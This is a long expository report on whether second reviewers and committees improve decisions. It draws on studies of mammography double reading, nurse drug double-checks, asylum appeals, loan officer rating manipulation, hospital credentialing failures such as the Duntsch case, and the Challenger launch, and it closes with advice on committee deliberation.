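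| *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* | The readers discussed the case | 1.24% → 1.36% | 4.6 → 5.0 |
| *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* | Consensus or arbitration | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.8 → 5.2 |

An arbitration stage therefore does not guarantee fewer false alarms. The effect depends on how many doubtful cases the arbitrators dismiss, and they have fewer to dismiss where readers recall very few women to begin with. Arbitrators can also dismiss real cancers. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes a first reader who correctly spotted a cancer but was overruled in the consensus discussion.

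The benefit of a second reading also depends on who does it. Two of the eight radiologists in that study were breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. Double reading raised average sensitivity from 63.9 to 68.6 percent, but sensitivity ranged from 62 to 77 percent depending on the radiologist. Choosing a better reader may therefore improve detection more than adding an average one.

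The extra cancers in the English data were also less advanced than the rest. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 millimeters across, compared with 16.7 for the others, and tended to be lower grade. About 31 percent of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22 percent of the others. Finding these early may save some women's lives, but other women may be treated for a disease that would never have harmed them. Finding the second reader's 627 cancers therefore probably benefits patients less, on average, than finding the same number of the first reader's. A second reviewer's extra findings could also matter less in other kinds of review if the first reviewer already catches the most obvious cases.

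A second check can come from software instead of another person. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each woman's images and helped them detect cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar risks.

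Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent with standard double reading. Both methods cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so the higher sensitivity did not come from recalling more healthy women. Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, though chance could explain that difference. The main aim was to test whether AI raised this rate by more than 20 percent, and it did not.

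The radiologists also had less reading to do. Gommers and colleagues used the AI system both to decide which cases needed a second reader and to help radiologists spot cancers, so the trial does not show how much each use contributed to the improvement. Still, it shows that having two people read every case is not always the best use of radiologists' time.

### Two nurses checking the same dose

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before the first gives it to a patient. The second nurse usually has the same training and incentives as the first, and the two often work side by side. The results of these checks are much less impressive than those for mortgages or mammograms.

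Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested double-checking in a simulation with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check caught one of the errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. The double check helped, but two-thirds of the pairs assigned to it still missed the error. Four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups.

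Real wards may not get even this benefit. Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. Part of the evidence is a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The hospital's policy required two nurses to check most doses independently, without telling each other what to expect. They did this for only 1 percent of those doses and shared information while checking 93 percent.

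Among doses that required a double check, the error rate was about 72 per 100 when nurses completed the check and 71 per 100 when they did not. This is weak evidence against double-checking, because nurses skipped or failed to complete the check for only 231 doses. The results are compatible with double-checking reducing the odds of an error by about a third or increasing them by about a fifth. Only 36 of the checks were independent, so the results provide almost no evidence about independent checks.

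When a double check was optional, doses that received one had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for doses that didn't. Perhaps nurses asked for one when they were unsure, which would be an informal escalation rule. However, the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general.

Westbrook and colleagues later tested independent checks in a simulation with 82 nurses. Pairs caught 77.7 percent of the planted errors, while nurses checking alone caught 66.3 percent. If the two checks had been independent and each as careful as a single check, the pairs would have caught about 89 percent. Some errors may have been hard for everyone to spot, but the nurses also seem to have checked less carefully in pairs. Westbrook reports that each nurse was 10 percent less likely to catch an error in a pair than alone.

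The benefit of working in pairs depended heavily on experience. Nurses with at least five years of experience caught 63 percent of errors alone and 83 percent in pairs, close to the rate expected if the two nurses missed errors independently. Less experienced nurses caught 73 percent alone and 67 percent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. An independent double check also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs, and nurses said it was not feasible on a busy ward.

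Westbrook also cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, identified 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

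This evidence supports Westbrook's case against requiring a second check for nearly every dose, but it does not show that a second reviewer is useless. The nurses rarely checked independently, and neither had a particular reason to look for the other's mistakes, whereas the bank's risk managers did have a reason to look for mistakes.

### Replacing a panel with one person

The US immigration system made roughly the opposite change, from a small committee to a single decision-maker. People who lose an asylum case before an immigration judge can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Department of Justice. Until March 2002, panels of three board members decided these appeals. After that, one member could decide most of them alone and could uphold the judge's decision without writing an opinion.

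*U.S. Asylum System* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the board made about 12,000 asylum decisions in 2001 and more than 22,000 a year from 2002 to 2004. The average appeal took about 1,100 days in 2000 and 400 in 2006. The share of decisions that favored the asylum seeker, including those that sent the case back to the judge, fell from 21 to 10 percent.

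After the change, panels still heard 8 percent of appeals. From 2004 to 2006, they favored the asylum seeker in 52 percent of their decisions, compared with 7 percent for single members. Not all of this gap can be attributed to the number of people deciding, because the appeals that went to panels were not a random sample. Before the change, when panels decided all asylum appeals, they favored the asylum seeker only 21 percent of the time.

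The overall fall from 21 to 10 percent is harder to dismiss because it occurred among people with and without lawyers, and among both those who applied for asylum on their own initiative and those who applied to avoid deportation. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so the strength of the cases could also have changed.

Nobody measured whether the decisions were correct, and GAO had no data on the facts and evidence in each case. The single members may have left more of the judges' mistakes uncorrected, or the panels may have been too ready to overturn sound decisions. The government also relaxed the requirement to explain decisions at the same time as it reduced the number of decision-makers, so the effects of the two changes are mixed together. After the change, Board members upheld the judge without an opinion in 44 percent of asylum appeals.

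### The missing comparisons

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of committee review and single-reviewer approval in hospital credentialing. The nearest study is probably *Hospital credentialing and quality of care* (Sloan, Conover and Provenzale, 2000). It surveyed community hospitals in North Carolina about their 1996 credentialing practices and compared the answers with deaths, complications and long hospital stays after six kinds of surgery in 1995, adjusting for differences between patients and between hospitals.

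This design can show whether stricter hospitals have better results, but it cannot isolate the effect of a committee. Strict hospitals may differ in other ways that the adjustments miss. For example, Sloan and colleagues found that teaching hospitals had stricter credentialing, and those hospitals also tend to have different staff and patients. The survey took place a year after the operations, so some hospitals may have changed their practices in between.

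The two federal agencies that oversee research ethics boards had not assessed how well the boards' reviews protect research participants, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The United States has about 2,300 of these boards, which are true committees and have reviewed studies on human subjects for decades. The agencies carry out few inspections, which check whether boards follow the regulations. One agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other, the Food and Drug Administration, averaged 133 a year from 2010 to 2021.

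Part of the problem is that nobody has a validated measure of a board's effectiveness. The boards are also only one of several protections, so it is hard to know which protection prevented a particular harm. GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to find ways of measuring effectiveness, and that they use those methods where appropriate. In October 2023 a federal advisory committee, SACHRP, called for common definitions, new measurement tools and research grants. A year later, the agencies held a public meeting about four possible approaches. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, although the government adopted no new approach.

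GAO suggested giving boards mock protocols, which are invented research proposals. A similar test could be used for hospital credentialing. Researchers could invent surgeons' files, plant problems in some of them, and send the same files to committees and to individual officers. They could then count how often each approved a flawed file or rejected a sound one. The test would not show how well either catches unsafe surgeons whose files show no problems.

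## The first stage: the file and the recommendation

In multi-stage review, most of the people who judge a case see only a file about it. At PeaceHealth Southwest Medical Center, nobody on the committees or the board has to watch the surgeon operate or speak to her former colleagues, so an omission from the file can mislead the reviewers at every stage.

Much therefore depends on the recommender. The recommender has to verify facts at their source, such as by asking the licensing board about a license instead of accepting the surgeon's copy. They also have to look for adverse evidence, which usually means contacting people the surgeon did not suggest.

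The report should keep findings separate from advice. "She has done 60 of these operations, and three patients needed a second one" is a finding, while "She is ready to work unsupervised" is advice. A committee that receives only the advice can accept or reject it but cannot tell whether it follows from the facts. The report should also list whatever the recommender could not check, because later readers may otherwise assume it was checked and no problems were found.

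### References that left out a drug problem

In 2001 Kadlec Medical Center, a hospital in Washington State, asked the right questions about an anesthesiologist but approved him without learning that he had a drug problem. Reavley (2008) sets out the facts in *Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates*, a federal appeals court opinion.

Robert Berry belonged to a group of anesthesiologists at Lakeview, a hospital in Louisiana. In November 2000, after nurses raised concerns, Lakeview found that he was withdrawing excessive amounts of the opioid Demerol without documenting them. The following March, staff found him asleep and groggy on duty. His partners fired him, writing that his condition put patients "at significant risk." Lakeview's chief executive locked the papers about him in an office, and nobody told the hospital's board, the state licensing board or the National Practitioner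 Data Bank.

Sixty-eight days after the termination letter, two of the partners wrote references for Berry and sent them to a staffing agency to pass on to future employers. One called him an excellent clinician and the other recommended him highly. When Berry applied to Kadlec that October, the hospital read the references and also sent Lakeview a detailed questionnaire about disciplinary action, signs of impairment and his judgment. Lakeview completed the forms for 13 of the 14 doctors it was answering inquiries about at the time, but for Berry it sent a short letter giving only his dates on staff, and blamed the large volume of inquiries.

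Kadlec approved Berry. In November 2002, one of his patients stopped breathing after a routine 15-minute operation and ended up in a permanent vegetative state. Kadlec's insurer paid $7.5 million to settle her family's claim, then sued Lakeview and Berry's former partners together with the hospital.

The court held the partners liable because their letters were misleading. It cleared Lakeview, whose letter left out everything important but did not praise Berry, and found that the hospital had no legal duty to disclose what it knew. A former employer that answered fully also risked a defamation claim. A recommender therefore cannot count on a former employer to volunteer bad news, at least where the law works this way.

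Kadlec's file contained two enthusiastic opinions, but the hospital's questionnaire had gone unanswered. Kadlec could have treated that as a reason to wait and called the number Lakeview's letter gave for further inquiries. A call might not have revealed the truth, since Lakeview's chief executive had locked the papers away, but a refusal to answer would have been a warning.

### What each hospital knew about Christopher Duntsch

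According to ProPublica's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal*, the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch operated on 37 patients in the Dallas area in about two years, and 33 of them were injured during or after surgery. In 2017 a Texas jury convicted him of seriously injuring one of them, and he received a life sentence. *Duntsch v. State of Texas* (Lang, 2018), the appeal opinion that upheld the conviction, includes testimony from staff at two of the hospitals where he worked. The two accounts show how information about him was or wasn't passed on.

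| Institution | What it decided | What people there knew or learned | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tennessee | Trained him as a surgeon | A complaint that he used drugs before seeing patients; he avoided a drug test and went to a program for impaired physicians | References praising his skills and work ethic |
| Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano | Granted privileges in 2011 | One patient paralyzed and another dead after surgery in early 2012; the executive committee found him at fault for both | A letter in April 2012 stating that all concerns were closed; the committee's findings in August, after another hospital asked |
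| Dallas Medical Center | Granted temporary privileges in July 2012 | One patient died and another suffered severe nerve damage after operations in his first week | No report to the National Practitioner Data Bank |
| Methodist Hospital in McKinney | Refused privileges in about July 2012 | Substandard care at Baylor | A report to the Data Bank in January 2013 |

Baylor's executive committee rightly recommended reporting Duntsch to the state medical board, and the hospital told him he would not operate there again. But he resigned, and his lawyer negotiated a letter stating that Baylor had never restricted or suspended his privileges. This may have been literally true, because Duntsch had agreed when the peer review committee asked him, after his first patient's paralysis, to stop scheduling surgery for two weeks and later to do only minor procedures. Baylor also did not have to report him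 to the Data Bank, because he had left voluntarily and his leave had lasted less than 31 days. Duntsch said he used the letter to get privileges at two Dallas hospitals, according to the Dallas Morning News' *Plano's Baylor hospital faces hard questions after claims against former neurosurgeon*.

Dallas Medical Center was looking for spine surgeons. Its chief executive testified that it granted Duntsch temporary privileges on about July 20, 2012, because Baylor had sent "a clean slate." The hospital had not finished checking his references. On July 24, Duntsch operated on Floella Brown, who died. The next day he operated on Mary Efurd, cutting off a nerve root and placing an implant in muscle instead of in her spine. The hospital revoked his privileges on July 27. Baylor's letter explaining that his care of two patients had fallen below the accepted standard was dated August 31.

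The longer route would probably have helped here. A full review like PeaceHealth Southwest Medical Center's can take up to 90 business days, which would have left time for Baylor's second letter to arrive. Methodist's refusal shows that a hospital could find out about Duntsch's record that summer. But by May 2013, four months after Methodist's report to the Data Bank, another Dallas hospital, University General, had given him privileges. Hospitals have to check the Data Bank for every applicant, so either University General did not look or it approved him anyway. Its administrators never explained the decision, but ProPublica suggests that the likely reason was revenue, since a neurosurgeon brings in an average of $2.4 million a year for a hospital.

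An earlier check might have stopped him before he reached any of these hospitals. A neurosurgery resident normally does about 1,000 operations in training. Prosecutors later obtained records from every hospital on Duntsch's CV and found that he had done fewer than 100 by the end of his residency and fellowship. His supervisors gave opinions of his ability in their references, and one of them was a family friend who had invested in his company. A list of his operations would have been much more useful to Baylor.

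### When the recommender is paid for approvals

Recommenders may also adjust the file because they benefit from approval. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) measured how often this happened at a large European bank, using 242,011 consumer loan applications from May 2008 to June 2010.

The bank had tried to take judgment out of these decisions. Loan officers entered facts such as the customer's income and debts, and software turned them into a rating from 1 (best) to 24. The software rejected any application with a rating worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the figures and request a new rating. Their bonus, which could reach 25 percent of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid.

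One customer wanted to borrow 4,000 euros. The loan officer entered debts of 23,000 euros and a monthly income of 1,900, and the software returned a rating of 12, just worse than the cut-off of 11. The officer raised the income to 1,950 and cut the debts to 10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then changed the debts to 19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to 10,000 and approved the loan.

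The overall pattern does not fit the correction of honest mistakes, though some loan officers may have been doing that. Repeated scoring jumped among applications whose first rating just missed the cut-off, and when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved with it. After the change, loan officers scored applications first rated 12 an average of 2.76 times, compared with 1.93 times for those first rated 11.

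The first rating helped predict defaults but the later change did not, although honest corrections should also have made the ratings more accurate. Before 2009, among loans that ended up exactly at the cut-off, 12.15 percent of those the loan officer had scored more than twice defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09 percent of the others. Among loans two notches better than the cut-off, the difference was only about half a percentage point.

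Defaults were higher when loan officers had reduced a customer's recorded debts and expenses. Income and assets required documents, but a loan officer could just leave out a debt. The bank checked the documents for a random sample of loans, but an omitted debt leaves no document in the file.

The bank's official systems also kept only the final version of each application. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier versions because a rarely used risk-management system had stored every attempt. Most loan officers did not know it did this. Anyone else who reviewed the 4,000-euro loan would have seen a customer with 10,000 euros of debt and an acceptable rating.

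In the later version of their study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They find manipulation among loan officers generally, with low performers doing more of it toward the end of the year.

A precise, known cut-off probably makes manipulation easier, because the recommender knows exactly how much has to change. Escalation rules like Springfield Memorial Hospital's, under which certain warning signs rule out the faster review, could create a similar problem. A department chair who badly needs a surgeon has a reason not to look hard for those signs.

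### How closely later stages follow the recommendation

A committee adds little if it adopts whatever the recommender proposes. Researchers can study this in tribunals that decide whether to discharge patients from secure psychiatric hospitals, because the hospitals record both the clinician's recommendation and the tribunal's decision. In the United Kingdom, these tribunals usually have a judge, a medical member and a lay member, and they can discharge a patient against the clinician's advice.

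*Predictors of Mental Health Review Tribunal (MHRT) outcome in a forensic inpatient population* (Jewell, Dean and colleagues, 2017) followed 79 patients in south London who went before a tribunal within two years. The clinician's recommendation was available for 75 of them.

| Clinician's recommendation | Tribunal discharged the patient | Tribunal upheld the detention |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 18 | 3 |
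| Continued detention | 9 | 45 |

The tribunals followed the recommendation in 63 of the 75 cases, or 84 percent. The odds of discharge were 30 times higher when the clinician supported it, but with so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 124 times.

This does not prove that the tribunals deferred to the clinicians. Tribunals and clinicians could both consider how the patient had behaved, and patients who had recently been violent were less likely to be discharged. The tribunals also disagreed with the clinician 12 times, and in 9 of those cases they discharged someone the clinician wanted to keep in the hospital.

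A better test of deference uses evidence that the clinician might have underweighted, such as actuarial risk scores, which apply a fixed formula to facts about a patient. According to Harris, Rawson and Beach (2005), research shows that these scores predict violent reoffending most accurately, yet decision-makers do not routinely use them. Hilton and Simmons (2001) found that tribunals at a maximum-security hospital in Canada followed the senior clinician's advice much more closely than the actuarial scores. If the clinicians had given the scores too little weight, the tribunals evidently did not correct for it.

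### A warning that stopped partway up

NASA used a four-level readiness review for the space shuttle. Contractors certified their own work at the lowest level, and each higher level reviewed what the level below submitted, up to senior officials at headquarters. On January 28, 1986, a joint in one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets failed soon after launch, and all seven people aboard died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that the booster contractor had initially recommended against launching.

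Engineers at that contractor, Morton Thiokol, feared that cold weather would stop the rubber O-rings in the joints from sealing properly. The evening before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, the company held a teleconference with managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Thiokol advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. The Marshall managers challenged this. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and sent a signed recommendation to launch.

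The Marshall managers considered the matter settled at their level and did not report it to the higher officials who would make the final decision. As with the bank's loans, only the last version of the recommendation went forward. The commission concluded that those officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

The evidence in the teleconference was also incomplete. The participants considered only the temperatures of earlier flights with heat damage to the O-rings, which showed no clear pattern because damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. The commission added the flights without damage. All 4 flights with O-ring temperatures of 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.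 The engineers were right to worry, and the undamaged flights would have made their case much stronger.

### Checking the first stage

Anyone assessing a layered review can check who chose the evidence in some past files. Berry's references came through the agency that was trying to place him, and one of Duntsch's referees was an investor in his company. If all the favorable evidence comes from people the applicant or recommender selected, the committee knows little more than that somebody was willing to help.

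Facts the recommender left out are harder to spot. Checking that the documents in a file are genuine would not have uncovered the missing debts at the bank. A better method is for the hospital to pick a random sample of old cases and have someone who has not seen the recommendation rebuild each file from outside sources, such as licensing boards, former employers and operating-room records. The hospital can then count the adverse facts missing from the originals. This takes a lot of work, but a few dozen files might be enough to reveal a serious problem.

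Some omissions are easier to find. A list of unanswered questions would have shown Kadlec's committee that Lakeview had told it almost nothing. When the evidence consists of bad outcomes, the committee should also know the total number of cases, including the ones that went well. If the recommender has changed a figure or reversed a recommendation, the committee should receive the earlier version and the reason for the change.

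The committee also needs access to the raw material and the people behind it, as the risk managers in Berg's mortgage study had. An assessor should check how often committee members use that access. If they have requested no extra documents in their last 50 cases, they are probably relying entirely on the recommender.

The dates in a file can reveal a problem even when the documents themselves look fine. An assessor can check whether the hospital granted privileges before the last reference arrived and, if it did, count the operations the surgeon performed in between.

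## The second stage: how the committee should deliberate

A committee can outperform a single reviewer because its members know different things about a case and make different mistakes. Discussion lets them pool what they know, but it can also spread one member's mistake to the others. The quality of the decision therefore depends heavily on when members form an opinion, when they reveal it and how they vote.

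Most research on committees of this kind comes from medical training, where groups of teachers decide whether medical students and residents (doctors training in a specialty) are ready to advance. This is fairly close to hospital credentialing, but the teachers have often worked with the person they are judging, while a credentials committee may know a surgeon only from her file.

### Whether discussion finds more problems

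*The effectiveness of formal evaluation sessions during clinical clerkships* (Hemmer and Pangaro, 1997) compared three ways of identifying medical students who knew too little. Teachers at a US medical school rated 124 students on a checklist, wrote comments about them and discussed them in a formal evaluation session. Sixteen students scored 300 or below on the end-of-course exam. The checklists had flagged 3 of the 16, the written comments 4 and the group session 7.

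Discussion therefore raised sensitivity from 19 or 25 percent to 44 percent. Hemmer and Pangaro describe the specificity of all three methods (the share of adequate students they correctly cleared) as excellent, so discussion did not raise sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone. But the session still missed nine of the 16, and the sample is small. If the session caught the same three students as the checklists, plus four more, the difference could be chance. Two equally good methods would produce a four-to-none split in extra catches about one time in eight. The exam also tested only knowledge, and a doctor who knows enough can still be unsafe.

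Teachers revealed more in a meeting than they had just written down, likely in part because they find it hard to put criticism on paper. Directors of training programs described this difficulty in *Judging residents' performance*, an interview study. If that difficulty accounts for most of the gain, a recommender who phoned each teacher might have found the same students without a meeting.

In *Does group discussion of student clerkship performance at an education committee…* (Gaglione, Moores and colleagues, 2005), committee members recorded their decisions about 23 struggling students before and after a group discussion. They changed 76 of 297 individual decisions, or about a quarter, which altered the grade or the remedial work for nine students. Members had expected only seven of the 76 changes, so a member who thinks there is nothing left to discuss may well be wrong.

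The discussions took 3,090 minutes of teachers' time, or nearly six hours for each student whose outcome changed. The changed decisions were not necessarily better. Members said they changed their decisions partly because of new data and a clearer understanding of the process, which are good reasons, and partly because other members influenced them, which may or may not be a good reason.

Little is yet known about whether committees get more decisions right than individuals do. *The Science of Effective Group Process* (Hauer et al., 2021) found few if any studies showing that these committees' decisions are accurate. *Programmatic assessment and competency development in postgraduate medical education* (Özturan, Daylan et al., 2026) reviewed 20 studies of the wider assessment systems that such committees belong to. None used random assignment, and most examined how the systems ran or what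 people thought of them. The advice below on running a committee therefore rests partly on experiments from other settings and partly on reasoning.

### Who should be on the committee

*Clinical Competency Committees* (Andolsek, Padmore and colleagues, 2023), a guidebook for residency programs, recommends five to seven members and no more than eight to ten. Who the members are probably matters more than the exact number, because five people with the same training and the same file tend to miss the same things.

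Junior and senior doctors, for example, seem to notice different problems. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (2009), surgeons and residents discussed cases as a group and then judged them anonymously. The odds of identifying a problem with a doctor's care were 3.6 times as high for residents as for senior surgeons. The senior surgeons were more likely to rate the care as controversial or inappropriate, and nobody established which group was right. A panel of only senior surgeons might therefore have raised fewer problems, while a panel of only residents might have treated them as less serious.

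A mixed committee helps only if its members speak freely. In *Interdisciplinary groups perform better than intradisciplinary groups in online group discussion activities*, discussion improved the scores of 47 of 50 groups of students. The three groups that did worse afterward all combined seven medical students with six nursing students, and the researchers suspected that some of these students had hesitated to speak frankly. A hospital that adds one nurse to a committee of surgeons should expect the same difficulty.

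People with a stake in the outcome can supply information without voting. Curtis, Kassam and colleagues (2023), in *Competence committees decision-making; an interplay of data, group orientation, and intangible impressions*, observed two Canadian committees that handled this differently. In one, the trainee's own adviser was a member and presented the case, while in the other a designated reviewer presented it and the adviser stayed at arm's length. Andolsek and colleagues point out that an adviser who also judges the trainee may have a conflict of interest, and suggest letting advisers attend as observers. Similarly, a department chair who has recommended a surgeon, and may badly need her, could answer the committee's questions and leave before the vote.

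The final decision-maker can also distort the discussion by joining in too early. In residency programs, the program director makes the final decision. Andolsek and colleagues warn directors not to arrive with ratings for the committee to approve. Directors who attend should mostly listen.

### Judging the case alone first

The Dutch Association of Paediatrics requires committee members to write down their judgments of each resident before they meet (Duitsman, Fluit and colleagues, 2019, *Design and evaluation of a clinical competency committee*). Breast screening provides the best evidence on why this matters, because some centers hide the first reader's opinion from the second and others show it.

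In their large English sample, Cooper and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first reader's opinion with those who could not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the opinion was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader wanted to recall about 2.3 percent of the women either way.

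These figures give a rough estimate of how often reviewers copy each other. If the second reader copies a recall with probability c and otherwise judges independently, then c + (1 − c) × 0.698 = 0.747, so c is about 0.16, or one recall in six. In the earlier example of a three-person committee whose chair speaks first, copying at this rate would remove 29 percent of the committee's advantage over the chair alone (1 − 0.84²). Copying could easily be more frequent when members sit in a room with a senior colleague than when a reader sees a mark on a screen.

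Hiding the first reader's opinion from the second made almost no difference to sensitivity, which was 82.4 percent with the opinion hidden and 82.6 percent with it visible. This suggests that seeing the opinion rarely prompted second readers to look again and find a cancer they would have missed. Specificity was slightly higher with the opinion hidden, at 96.89 percent compared with 96.68, or about two fewer false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. This is probably because cases usually skip arbitration when both readers agree on a recall, so nobody can dismiss a false alarm that the second reader has copied.

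The centers chose whether to hide opinions, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Even the first readers recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their opinion. But Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction in recalls within six centers that used both practices.

Hiding the first opinion had a different benefit in a Dutch program, where it helped radiologists detect a larger share of cancers. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, by Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, covers 87,487 mammograms from 2009 to 2011. The program hid or showed the first opinion in alternate months. It had no arbitration and recalled every woman about whom the radiologists disagreed. It detected 83.1 percent of cancers with the opinion hidden and 75.5 percent with it visible, but hiding the opinion also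 led to about four more recalls per 1,000 women.

The effect of independent opinions thus depends on what happens when they conflict. In England disagreements went to arbitration, and the main gain was fewer false alarms, while in the Netherlands they led to a recall, and the main gain was fewer missed cancers. The Dutch researchers later asked a third reader to settle the disagreements retrospectively. According to Cooper and colleagues, this reduced recalls from 3.3 to 2.2 percent when first opinions were hidden, but brought sensitivity back down to 76 percent. A program mainly concerned with missed cancers might reasonably prefer to recall women when readers disagree. The southern Dutch region described in *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management* made hiding first opinions standard practice in 2015.

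A credentials committee can copy this method fairly easily. Members would receive the findings in the file without the department chair's recommendation, write down a provisional judgment, and only then see the recommendation. They would also need to stay willing to change that judgment. Andolsek and colleagues warn that members who arrive with a settled verdict undermine the discussion. One remedy is for each member to also write down what evidence would change their mind.

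### Facts before opinions

Committees tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the group has enough information to find the best option but no single member does. *Understanding Competence Committee Implementation and Decision-Making Practices* (Acai, 2021) describes the classic 1985 experiment in which Stasser and Titus gave some facts to every member of a group and others to only one member. The groups were more likely to discuss facts several members already had, and made worse decisions as a result.

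Suppose a surgeon's file contains four favorable facts that all five members of a committee have read. Three members also each know a different unfavorable fact: a complaint from nurses, a former colleague's refusal to give a reference, and an unexplained gap in her career. Each member knows four good things and at most one bad thing, so all five lean toward approval. If they shared what they know, they might well reject her.

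This can happen even if nobody is hiding anything. Suppose each member independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all five know has an 83 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one member knows. The chance that all three warnings come up is less than 3 percent. If everyone has already announced that they favor approval, a member with a single doubt has even less reason to mention it.

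The simplest remedy is to ask every member, before anyone gives an opinion, what they know that is not in the file. Acai recorded 17 hours of meetings at four competence committees, which decide on residents' progress, and found that such information often mattered. In one meeting, the chair had seen an assessor mark unreasonably harshly at a resident's clinical exam, so the committee gave that assessor's marks less weight. In another, members worried that a resident lacked initiative until the program director told them about the resident's health problem. They then promoted the resident on condition that the right support was in place.

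Private information is hard for other members to check, though. In a third meeting, the director assured the committee that at least 30 pages of letters supported a decision, and a member objected that the committee had not seen them. If members submit what they know a few days ahead, someone has time to verify it, which also gives the person under review some protection from rumor.

A credentials committee may have little private information to share, since its members have often never met the applicant. The hospital can change this by asking each member to make a different inquiry. If the applicant is a surgeon, one member could call her former operating-room manager, another a colleague she did not list as a referee, and a third the hospital she left most recently. This takes more work than circulating one file, but the members can then learn from one another.

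Experts disagree about who should speak first. Hauer and colleagues suggest starting with either the member who knows most about the resident or the most junior member. The most knowledgeable person can correct misunderstandings early, but if that person is also senior, the others may simply agree. A committee can get the benefits of both orders by holding two rounds. In the first, members share facts, starting with whoever knows most. In the second, they give their opinions, starting with the most junior and ending with the chair.

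The evidence on whether certain members dominate deliberations is mixed. *The Effects of Group Dynamics on Resident Progress Committee Deliberations* (Williams, Schwind and colleagues, 2005) examined this directly. According to *We need to talk* (Hemmer and Kelly, 2017), neither that study nor the one by Gaglione and colleagues found that certain individuals dominated, and what mattered was the information under discussion. But members in the Gaglione study, which Hemmer co-authored, did name other members' influence as a reason for changing their minds, though that could simply mean that someone made a good argument.

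Program directors in *Judging residents' performance* had noticed that faculty meetings tended to follow the first or loudest opinion, so they gave less weight to what they heard there. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, some members of British research ethics committees also described the chair as quite influential. Speaking in a set order takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even though some committees may not have this problem.

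### Someone to argue the other side

A committee can also assign one member to argue against the recommendation. Andolsek and colleagues describe a residency program that does this in a debate-like format. The resident's mentor presents the resident's accomplishments, a second reviewer presents the difficulties, and then the whole committee discusses both.

The best evidence that opposition helps comes from the European bank's risk managers, who had a reason to look for problems because the bank blamed them for bad loans. A committee member assigned to play devil's advocate has no such reason, and the others can easily discount objections they know someone had to make. Nobody seems to have tested whether assigned opposition makes credentialing or promotion committees more accurate.

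The role is more likely to help if it includes some investigation. The opponent could receive the file a week early, contact one source that the recommender did not use, and report the strongest case against approval that the facts support. If the recommendation is to reject the surgeon, the opponent should make the case for approving her, because false rejections also do harm. Rotating the role would prevent one member from becoming known for always objecting.

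Giving every case this treatment would take a long time. Curtis and colleagues found that the two Canadian committees discussed only 5 of 28 cases in depth. The committees spent an average of 13 minutes on each trainee they considered weaker and about 5 minutes on each of the others. At 13 minutes each, the larger committee's 12 cases would have taken more than two and a half hours instead of 90 minutes.

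Members' private judgments before the meeting can help a committee decide where to spend its time. If the members disagree, or if anyone thinks the file is incomplete, the case deserves a full discussion with an assigned opponent. Unanimous cases can usually go faster. However, the members may all be wrong, for example about an unsafe surgeon with a spotless file, so the committee should also discuss a few randomly chosen unanimous cases in depth.

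### How to vote

Many committees try to reach a consensus, which can hide how divided they are. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, an average of 50 percent of respondents identified a quality problem in each case, even after discussing it. If the chair had asked whether everyone agreed and nobody had spoken up, the group might have appeared unanimous. Hauer and colleagues warn that groups often take silence for assent.

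A private vote after the discussion avoids this. The number of votes needed for approval should depend on which error is worse, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The committee should set that number before anyone knows which surgeon is under review, because otherwise members who like an applicant can argue for a lower number in her case.

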